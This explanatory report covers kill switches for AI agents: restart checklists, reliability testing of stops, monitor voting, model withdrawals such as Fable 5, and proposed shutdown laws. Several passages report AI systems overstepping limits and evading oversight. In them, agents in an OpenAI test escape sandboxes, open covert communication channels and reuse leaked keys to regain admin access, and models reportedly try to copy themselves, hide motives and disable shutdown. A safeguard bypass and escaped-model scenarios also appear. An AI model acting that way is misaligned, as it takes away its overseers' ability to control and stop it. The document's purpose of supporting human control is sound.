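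Before that restart, OpenAI ran a large test in which its strongest models attacked its offline training environments, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Such a test gives much stronger evidence about containment than a trial period without incidents, because the attackers are looking for flaws. That evidence still depends on the attackers being at least as capable as the model OpenAI wants to contain.

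OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because new abilities in AI models are hard to predict. But even a short document might have helped on 7 July if it had required the responders to explain why the agents had behaved as they did.

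### Faults that survive a restart

Restarting a program often fixes a problem because it clears the program's temporary state. But an agent keeps much of its state elsewhere, and the new run may read it all back in.

| Where the fault survives | Example | What to do before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and checkpoints | The agent has stored an old price list | Correct the entry, or go back to a version from before the fault |
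| Queues | Sixty wrong invoices are waiting to go out | Hold the queue and check or delete its contents |
| Credentials | The agent copied a key or created a new account | Replace the keys and remove unknown accounts |
| Shared files and web pages | A document still contains an attacker's instructions | Remove the document or block access to it |
| The model itself | Training rewarded the unwanted behavior | Retrain the model, replace it or restrict its tools |

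In OpenAI's incident, agents in a separate run on 19 July found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents ran on a different model, so withdrawing the original model wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI's later response included rebuilding the affected systems from scratch, which is slower than deleting known files but also removes things that investigators have missed.

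Part of the problem may also have been in the model. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Investigators found that serious forms of unauthorized communication had become more common during one of that model's training runs. Wiping the repository deleted the agents' messages but couldn't change any behavior the model had learned in training.

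Restoring an agent to its exact state before a stop, as MuleSoft's function does, is most useful after a false trip, because after a real fault the restored state may include the cause. An agent that starts from an empty state has no record of which actions the previous run completed and may repeat them, so the operator should give it a checked list of finished work along with a clean memory.

### Transient and persistent halts

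An operator can build the choice of reset rule into the system. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) separates halts that may clear automatically from halts that only a person may lift. The distinction, which comes from an earlier paper in the same series, uses a drift score that estimates how far the agent has moved from its approved starting conditions.

A halt is transient if the score reaches the limit θ but falls below it again within a fixed time Δ*T*. It is persistent if the score stays at or above θ for all of Δ*T*. For example, with a limit of 0.3 and a window of ten minutes, a halt is transient if the score jumps to 0.5 and is back at 0.2 after four minutes.

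A transient halt goes to an automatic recovery process with a limited number of attempts. If these fail, the halt becomes persistent. For a persistent halt, a registered person must choose one of three outcomes:

- resume once, within a stated scope
- permanently refuse the action
- change the approved starting conditions

The agent's software can't make that last change by itself. Otherwise it could end any halt by redefining its current behavior as normal.

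The person who decides whether the agent may restart signs the decision with a private cryptographic key. The signature covers the evidence from the system, the person's reasons and the scope of the permission, so changing any of these later invalidates it. An operator can also require signatures from two or more people. In tests with simulated agents, all 3,812 halts ended in either automatic recovery or a signed decision. When the system required two signatures, all 2,000 attempts to get approval with a single key failed.

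These results show that the rules and signatures work as designed, but not that people approve the right restarts. The record makes it possible to find out who signed a decision, but it doesn't prevent someone with a valid key from signing a harmful one, as Fernandez acknowledges.

Duration is also a poor measure of severity. An agent that deletes a live database may behave normally a second later, so the timed rule could classify the halt as transient. OpenAI's message board disappeared when staff rebuilt the repository, so a score based on the agents' messages would have dropped immediately. Operators should treat any forbidden or irreversible action as persistent, even if the warning is brief, and use the timed rule only for faults such as missing data or a lost connection.

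The length of the window also needs testing. Fernandez measured how long six open models took to drift past a limit, and the times differed by a factor of up to 1.7. One model didn't drift at all within 500 steps. A window that suits one model may therefore be too short or too long for its replacement.

### Releasing a stop without starting the machine

Industrial safety rules separate releasing an emergency stop from restarting the machine, two actions that software often combines. Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, the release "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". After a worker pulls out the red button, someone must still give a separate start command. This protects anyone still reaching into the machine when the button comes out.

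An agent's queue creates a similar danger. Suppose 300 jobs have queued up while an agent was stopped. If releasing the stop also restarts the agent, it may begin sending them before anyone has checked whether they are still correct. If release and restart are separate commands, the agent stays idle after the release. The operator can then inspect the queue, confirm that the new limits are in force and start a single job.

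The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, also requires that a machine with several emergency stops not restart until someone has released every one that was used. This is a good rule for agents too. The billing and security teams may stop the same agent for different reasons, so the billing team's release should lift only its own stop, and the agent should stay blocked until the security team releases its stop too. A single on/off switch can't do this because it doesn't record each team's stop separately.

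### A worked restart checklist

Suppose a circuit breaker stops the invoice agent after ten wrong invoices, with another in flight and 60 waiting in the queue. The operator could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the reset rule.** The agent has harmed customers and nobody knows why, so the stop stays latched until a person finds the cause.
2. **Reproduce the fault.** An engineer replays the ten cases in a closed test system. All ten come out wrong, and the record shows that the agent had saved an old price list in its memory.
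3. **Test the fix.** The engineer replaces the list, and all ten cases come out right. If each case still had an even chance of going wrong, ten successes would have a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The engineer also runs 50 ordinary invoices to check that the change hasn't caused new errors.
4. **Remove what could bring the fault back.** The engineer deletes the 60 waiting invoices, removes the old list from the saved checkpoints, and checks for scheduled jobs or keys that the agent may have created.
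5. **Settle unfinished actions.** The email service's records show that the in-flight invoice went out, so 11 customers need a correction.
6. **Get approval.** The head of billing reads the evidence and signs a permission that covers only this agent and expires after two days.
7. **Release the stop, then start the agent.** The operator confirms that no other team has a stop in force, releases the latch and checks that the agent is idle with an empty queue. A separate command starts it.
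8. **Begin slowly.** The agent sends one invoice every five minutes. A person checks each one first, and the breaker now trips on a single error instead of ten.
9. **Set the conditions for normal work in advance.** The agent returns to full speed after 300 correct invoices, which takes 25 hours. If it still got one invoice in 100 wrong, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching that number without an error. If the breaker trips again, the stop stays latched and the investigation goes back to step 2.

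## Testing whether the stop will work

People notice when a stop trips for no reason, because work halts, but a broken stop can go unnoticed because even a working one does nothing on an ordinary day. Suppose a company installs a kill switch in January. In March, the security team replaces the password the switch uses to reach the gate. In May, a developer adds a refund tool that bypasses the gate and calls the payment service directly. In August, the only person allowed to use the switch leaves the company. The agent works normally all year, so the company doesn't discover these three problems until November, when it tries to stop the agent and can't.

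Refineries and chemical plants have the same difficulty with emergency shutdown systems, which may sit idle for years. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches to these systems and asks how anyone will verify that an intervention has worked. Plant engineers test their systems regularly and use a simple formula to decide how often.

### How often to test

The formula estimates the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety system is out of order when something happens that it should handle. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses this measure to grade systems that rarely have to act. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a lecture summary on the standard, gives the usual approximation for a single system:

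probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. The chance that the stop breaks between two tests is about λτ. If it breaks, it is as likely to do so early in that period as late, so on average it stays broken for half the period before the next test reveals the fault.

If a stop has one hidden failure every two years on average, λ is 0.5 a year.

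- **Yearly tests:** 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. The stop is out of order for a quarter of the time.
- **Monthly tests:** 0.5 × 1/12 / 2 ≈ 0.02. The stop is out of order for about a week a year.

If the company has a real emergency every two years, the stop will fail during an emergency about once every eight years if the company tests it yearly, and about once a century if it tests monthly.

The approximation is less accurate for long intervals, and Vatn recommends it only when λτ is below 0.01. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>)/(λτ), gives 0.21 for yearly tests and still about 0.02 for monthly ones.

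The standard's lowest grade requires a failure probability below 0.1, which the stop meets with monthly tests but not with yearly ones. Meeting that limit doesn't guarantee the grade, because according to Vatn the standard quantifies only random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. An agent's stop is more likely to break because somebody changed a password or added a tool, so its failures cluster around changes.

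The stop is therefore worth testing after every change as well as on a schedule. If 80 per cent of hidden failures come from changes that the company knows about, a test after each change catches those almost at once. The other 20 per cent occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, so adding these tests to monthly ones cuts the probability that the stop has an undetected failure at any given moment from 0.02 to about 0.004.

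Software can also be tested far more often than a refinery valve. An automatic test every night would lower the probability to (0.5 × 1/365) / 2, or about 0.0007.

All these figures hold only if each test finds every fault. Suppose the nightly test checks only that the stop button responds, and misses a fifth of the possible failures. These missed failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, so after three years there is a 26 per cent chance that the stop is broken even though it has passed every test.

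An emergency stop also depends on people, and a nightly test of the gate doesn't reveal that the person on call has lost access. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand's slides to accompany a textbook on safety-critical systems, adds up the failure probabilities of the parts that must all work. If the human side, like the gate, has a hidden failure every two years and the company tests it with a drill every three months, its probability of failure is about 0.06, and the gate's 0.0007 adds little to the total. Monthly drills would reduce the total to about 0.02, while a second gate would barely change it.

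An operator rarely knows the failure rate λ in advance but can estimate it from test records. If a company tests 25 similar stops for a year and finds 10 hidden failures, the estimated rate is 10/25, or 0.4 failures per stop per year. Records for a single stop give a much less reliable estimate. A stop that fails three times a year on average would still pass twelve monthly tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

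### Two stops that can fail together

A second stop helps a lot if it fails independently of the first. The table covers an agent with two stops, either of which can halt it, with the same rate of hidden failures as before. Here β is the share of failures that disable both stops at once.

| Arrangement | Formula | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One stop, yearly tests | λτ/2 | 0.25 |
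| One stop, monthly tests | λτ/2 | 0.02 |
| Two stops, monthly tests, no shared failures | (λτ)²/3 | 0.0006 |
| Two stops, monthly tests, a tenth of failures shared | [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2 | 0.003 |

The third result is higher than the square of the second, which would be about 0.0004. Each stop is most likely to be broken just before a test, so if the operator tests both on the same day, they are most likely to be broken at the same time. According to Vatn, testing the second stop halfway between tests of the first makes it about 38 per cent less likely that both are broken at once, without adding tests.

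Shared failures make up about four fifths of the last result, 0.0026. Adding a third identical stop would lower it only to 0.0021, whereas halving the shared failures of the first two would lower it to 0.0016. So an operator who already has two stops should usually make them more different before adding another.

An agent's stops can easily share a weakness. Two gates may read the same list of cancelled runs, or two alerts may go to the same phone. A gate and a way to revoke the agent's credentials make a better pair if they run on different systems and different people hold the keys. One careless employee could still misconfigure both, so no real pair is fully independent.

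### Requiring one, two or three signals

According to Vatn, the two main functions of a safety system are to act when needed and to avoid tripping without cause. Plants often balance the two by having several sensors vote on whether to trip, and an AI agent's operator can do the same with the monitors that trigger a stop.

Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and the monitors' errors are independent. The last two columns give the total cost for the earlier example, with 10 harmful runs in 100,000 and a cost of $50 per false trip.

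| The stop trips if | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs stopped | Total cost if each harmful run wastes $200 | Total cost if each does $100,000 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor objects | 10% | 1% | $50,200 | $150,000 |
| Either of two objects | 1% | 2% | $99,500 | $109,500 |
| Both of two object | 19% | 0.01% | $880 | $190,500 |
| Any two of three object | 2.8% | 0.03% | $1,550 | $29,500 |

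For a loop that wastes $200, the best rule is to require both monitors to agree. It misses almost a fifth of the loops, but the spending cap limits the cost of each one. The same rule is the worst of the four when a harmful run does $100,000 of damage. A two-out-of-three vote is best in that case because it removes nearly all the false trips and misses few harmful runs.

The less expensive rule also depends on the size of the stop. If a smaller stop costs only 50 cents when made by mistake, stopping whenever either of two monitors objects costs about $11,000 in total, compared with $28,000 for requiring two of three monitors to object.

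Monitors that vote on whether to stop a run need to fail independently, just as two stops do. Three copies of the same model reading the same log will tend to miss the same harmful runs, so their combined vote is little better than using one copy. A language model, a count of deleted records and a decoy credential make a better combination because they are less likely to miss the same runs.

The operator must also decide how to count a monitor that has stopped responding. In a safety stop that requires two of three monitors to vote to halt, the unresponsive monitor could count as one of those votes, so that either of the other two can trigger the stop alone. For a loop detector, it is usually cheaper to ignore the unresponsive monitor and rely on the spending cap.

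### A test programme

Most of the seven tests in the table can run automatically in a copy of the system with mock tools, but the drill needs the people who would handle a real emergency and the accounts they would use.

| Test | How to run it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated loop | Give the agent a task it can never finish, with imitation costs | Spending exceeds the cap by more than the calculated overspend |
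| Decoy harmful action | Have the agent try to delete a dummy record through every tool that can delete | The record disappears, or no alert arrives |
| Stop during a tool call | Press stop while a slow tool is running | The action takes effect after the system has confirmed the stop |
| Sub-agents | Let the agent start helpers and background jobs, then stop it | Any helper or job continues |
| Loss of the gate | Shut down the gate, then separately cut the connection to it | Any risky action goes through |
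| Timed drill | Send a realistic alert to the person on call, without warning | The stop takes longer than the harm allows, or the person can't operate it |
| Rehearsed restart | Release the stop with a wrong job in the queue | The job runs before anyone checks it, or the agent repeats a finished action |

A stop that blocks everything could pass the first six tests, so each session should include some ordinary tasks that have to finish. Testers should also write down what counts as a failure before they start, as *Stop Means Stop* did, so that they aren't tempted to excuse an email sent half a second after the stop.

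Hemingway simulates a loop in which the agent calls an imitation tool five times a second and never decides that it has finished, so only an outside control can end the run. One such control is a flag that the agent checks before each step. The example code keeps the flag in an environment variable, in place of the shared database that Hemingway suggests for real use. But a program gets its own copy of these variables when it starts, so setting the flag from another window won't stop an agent that is already running. A test would have to set the flag during a run to reveal this fault, because the stop works if the flag is set before the agent starts. The code also fails open, letting the agent run if the flag is missing, although the post recommends failing closed.

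The moment of the stop therefore needs to vary. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends pressing stop at six points:

- before the request goes to the model
- while the reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook, which is a small program that runs at a fixed point in the loop
- during a tool call
- while the software waits to retry

It repeats the approval and hook tests thirty times each, because some faults appear only when two events happen in an unlucky order. One of its stop tests failed once in ten runs for no known reason. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while thirty runs have about a 4 per cent chance.

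Testers should judge the result by what happened outside the agent. In the same study, the author interrupted a 30-second command, and the software immediately reported that it had been "aborted before completion". But the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials. A test based only on that report would have passed every time. The reliable evidence is the mail server's log for a decoy email and the database for a decoy deletion.

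For each test, the operator should record the versions of the agent and its tools, the credentials in use, and every action that took effect after the stop. The operator should also record the times of the alert, the response, the decision and the last action, since these show which part of the delay to shorten. The list of tools to test should come from the agent's live configuration, because a test based on the gate's own list would miss the tools that bypass the gate.

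Tests can also stop working unnoticed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes software that can run in more than one mode. A full comparison of two modes found 32 recorded results and six test files that were failing in one of them, which nobody had noticed because the default test run covered only the other. Occasionally introducing a deliberate fault, such as an expired password, shows whether the tests still detect faults.

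Testing the stop on a copy of the system can't reveal faults that exist only in the live one, such as a wrong password. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, says in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." In the same article, Sultan Meghji, formerly chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that stopping an AI system in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an incident. An operator can address both concerns by stopping one live agent at a time, at a quiet hour, with staff ready to take over its work.

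### How many organizations have tested a stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found a publicly documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop even though they can run by themselves: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

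The index is based on documentation available through the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behavior, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some agents may therefore have a stop that is not documented. The tests of agent frameworks also showed that a documented stop may not work.

The best available evidence on testing is a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff. Only 12 per cent of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to *The AI Security Gap*. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39 per cent didn't know whether such a process existed, and 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take to halt a system after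 a security incident.

Some of those people may work for organizations that have a tested process they haven't heard of, so 12 per cent could be too low. But the respondents work in auditing, security and related jobs, and some would presumably have to help in an emergency. In an earlier preview of the poll, ISACA reported that 32 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour, but nobody timed a shutdown. ISACA sells training in AI security and auditing, so it has some interest in showing a gap in preparedness.

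The other surveys come from companies that sell security, backup or compliance products, which have a stronger interest in the results. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), based on 459 respondents, says that 23 per cent of organizations with AI in production have never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77 per cent have not necessarily tested it, because the same report says most organizations have no kill switch. It puts the share that do have one at 30 per cent in its tables and 21 per cent in its text.

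Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked 230 US bankers in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34 per cent named kill-switch procedures and another 38 per cent named reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline in American Banker is misleading because it adds the two figures together and presents the total as banks that lack both. A bank can also have a working kill switch and still consider this the area where it is least prepared.

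Two backup companies, Keepit and Rubrik, asked about recovery after an agent causes damage, which is a different ability from stopping the agent. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of the more than 300 IT decision-makers Keepit surveyed were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32 per cent tested the plans monthly. The other 68 per cent would include companies that test every three months, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. According to a Rubrik release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, 30 per cent of organizations have robust, tested ways to reverse agents' harmful actions, though respondents had to judge for themselves what "robust" meant.

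## Shutting down a model for all its users

An operator can stop its own agents without disturbing anyone else's. A developer can withdraw a model from everyone who uses it, and a government can order the developer to do so. Withdrawing the model also stops agents that were working properly, and their operators can't reverse the withdrawal.

### Who controls each level

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe kill switches at several levels, from the chips that run a model to the software that lets it act. Each level has an "intervention owner" with technical control over it, who may not be the model's developer. The table applies this idea to six levels, using their examples for networks and chips.

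| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The company running the agent | End one run | Switch off the application | Other applications that use the model |
| Account | The model provider | Suspend one customer's key | Suspend every account with a suspicious pattern of use | A new account under another name |
| Model service | The model provider | Disable one capability | Withdraw the model from everyone | Copies of the model elsewhere |
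| Cloud | The cloud company | Shut down one rented machine | Close a customer's whole account | Machines at other cloud companies |
| Network | Network operators | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Work that needs no connection |
| Chips | The data center's operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the data center | Other data centers |

Whoever orders a stop should look for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. If a criminal is using a hosted model to write phishing emails, the provider can suspend the criminal's account. Withdrawing the model would also stop the emails, but it would interrupt every other customer's work.

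An agent that runs without its operator's knowledge is harder to stop, especially if its model runs outside the developer's servers. If the agent has left its test environment but still gets every decision from those servers, the developer can cut it off there without finding its tools. If it has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented machine, the developer can't shut it down from its own servers. Someone has to find the machine, work out which company controls it and get that company to act.

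Several copies make this worse. If investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each of five copies within a day, and the searches are independent, they have only a 59 per cent chance of finding all five (0.9⁵). Any copy they miss could make more copies. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore expect that stopping an escaped agent would require a combination of broader stops and more coordination between the stops' owners. Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", but that stopping a system worldwide is almost impossible. Vermeer has also explored a much more speculative response, in which other AI agents hunt down and disrupt the rogue one.

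### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it, for defensive security work.

The dates and times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

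| Date (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | An export-control letter arrived |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access |
| 26 June | The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
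| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to the public |

The 90-minute deadline passed without a withdrawal. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. The letter, which had legal force, barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The order called for blocking individual accounts, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of those models. Its other models stayed available.

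*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Nolan also reports the government's account, from a post on X by White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency checked Amazon's finding and concluded that the safeguards could be bypassed.

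Anthropic didn't deny the bypass but called it narrow. It said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Amazon's report included code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the report because Anthropic showed it to her, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

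Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. No provider can yet prevent every bypass, so in its view applying that standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of leading models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

A narrower shutdown might have been possible. When its safeguards block a request, Fable 5 now sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests there while it worked on a fix. But software would still have had to recognize those requests, and officials were worried because someone had got past such a filter.

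By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also wrongly flags ordinary coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes security commitments like these as the condition for lifting the controls.

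The release therefore seems to have depended on the safeguards, although the order was about nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear how Anthropic had dealt with access by foreign nationals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, a few days before the controls ended, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve the model's return.

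### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Export law was an odd way to shut down a model. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a power specifically for this purpose. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

**Who is covered.** The bill applies to companies that run a covered AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. A new company with a dangerous model but no sales in the previous year would not be covered, and it seems that a company that only publishes its model's weights for others to run would not be either. The Secretary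 must update these definitions every year and could close such gaps.

A covered company must be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

**Triggering incidents.** The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that one of these has occurred outside structured testing:

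- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights

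An order must be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill itself doesn't require them.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions and up to $2 million for other violations. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine with 15 per cent of its revenue. The Attorney General could also take a company to court.

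**Appeals.** A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request counts as refused if there is no decision by then. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no duty to review it later and no test for releasing the model. It requires an audit to confirm that the stop took effect, but nothing comparable for the restart. Reconsideration would end within a week, whereas Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve the June case. A company that fixed its model in the third week would have no set procedure for asking the Secretary to release it, though it could still go to court. Making orders expire after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed them with reasons would fill this gap.

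According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable case and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that July, but its text doesn't fit either case well. A bypass that researchers found in testing probably isn't a covered incident, because the model had neither caused the required damage nor escaped anyone's control. OpenAI's models were in an evaluation, which may count as structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs.

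### Where the proposals stand

None of these US proposals appears to have become law. Hall reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September, and a search found no later action. A search also found no report of a hearing or vote on Senate bill 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the recent kill-switch proposals.

*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. The AI Emergency Button Act comes from Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr.

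California's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November, including how to require a kill switch. The order did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have done so, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would make companies develop verified shutdown procedures and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California would need new legislation to create that power.

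Computer Weekly reports that British Labour MP Alex Sobel has backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centers and AI models in a dire emergency.

### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

A government can act when a company puts off a shutdown for commercial reasons. In June, officials failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but the letter led to its withdrawal in under five hours. That is quick for a government, but the agent that sends five wrong invoices a minute would have sent about 1,400 more in that time. State orders are therefore more useful against dangers that last for days, and operators still need their own stops for faster ones.

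Supporters of the House bill also argue that reliable shutdown mechanisms would help the industry, because customers would trust AI with more important work. They cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. Requiring that ability is a weaker measure than letting the government decide when to use it.

The main harm is to users who have done nothing wrong. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. In an open letter quoted by Sy and Hudgins of PBS, dozens of researchers and tech workers complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", the people who find and repair security flaws.

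A longer shutdown requires stronger evidence. Suppose withdrawing a model costs its users $50 million a day, whether or not the threat is real, and the feared attack would cause $10 billion of damage. An 18-day shutdown costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 9 per cent chance of preventing the attack. A one-day shutdown costs $50 million, so the chance need only exceed 0.5 per cent, provided one day is enough to establish whether the threat is real. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short emergency order, but the government should need better evidence to extend it.

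A government can also use a shutdown power to punish a company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. In March, a federal judge found support for an inference that this was illegal retaliation, but an appeals court sided with the government in April. Sacks denied that the June order was related to this dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said it was impossible to tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme view of national security. Published reasons and a quick independent review would make the motive easier to judge. The House bill requires a report on each order to Congress, but not to the public.

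Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A company that expects a frank report to lead to a shutdown has a reason to delay the report or play down the incident.

Some systems are also beyond the reach of a shutdown order. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese developer, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and the order to Anthropic had no effect on it. No government can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the shutdown switch. Shutdown orders should therefore not be the only safeguard, but they are still worth having because many of the most capable models run on servers that their developers control.

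### Chips that run only while they receive a signal

Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests building a control into every data-center chip. An authority would send a message every minute, and a chip that didn't receive it would stop working. A secure version might work like this:

1. The authority signs a message containing the current time with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks the signature and the time, so that nobody can keep it running with an old recording.
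3. If no valid message arrives within the permitted period, the chip stops computing.

This would stop an escaped model even if nobody could find it, as long as it was running on these chips. But if the authority doesn't know which chips the model is using, it has to stop all of them, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. Separate signals for each data center would allow a narrower stop, but only once someone had located the model.

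The signal could also fail by accident. A service that works 99.99 per cent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If chips stop after one missed minute, any longer interruption shuts down every data center that relies on the signal. If they can run for an hour without it, most interruptions do no harm, but a dangerous model can also run for another hour. An attacker could keep a rogue system running by stealing the key, or shut down other systems by blocking the signal.

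The idea is only a suggestion so far, and it would not affect existing chips. If operators replaced a fifth of them each year, 40 per cent would still lack the control after three years.

### Preparing for a provider's shutdown

An organization that relies on agents should assume that its main model could become unavailable within a few hours and remain so for weeks. Programs that called Fable 5 began returning errors immediately, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on a little-known technology site. The post advised developers to switch temporarily to older Claude models and to keep a second company's model ready.

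| Fallback | What it survives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | The loss of one model | Fails if the provider or the account is cut off |
| Another provider's model | The loss of one provider | May handle instructions and tools differently |
| An open-weight model on the organization's own machines | The loss of all hosted models | Often less capable, and needs hardware and staff |
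| People | The loss of all models | Slow and expensive |

The older Claude models would have been enough in June, but a wider order could have removed them too. A second provider might be overloaded, because many other customers would be switching on the same evening, so it helps to ask in advance how much capacity the provider will guarantee.

The organization should test the fallback model on its own past tasks. Suppose the main model gets 2 per cent of support replies wrong and the fallback 6 per cent. At 400 replies a day, mistakes rise from 8 to 24, which may be acceptable for routine questions but not for refunds. The team also needs to recalibrate the agent's monitors, since a different model makes different mistakes. A person should approve the switch for risky work.

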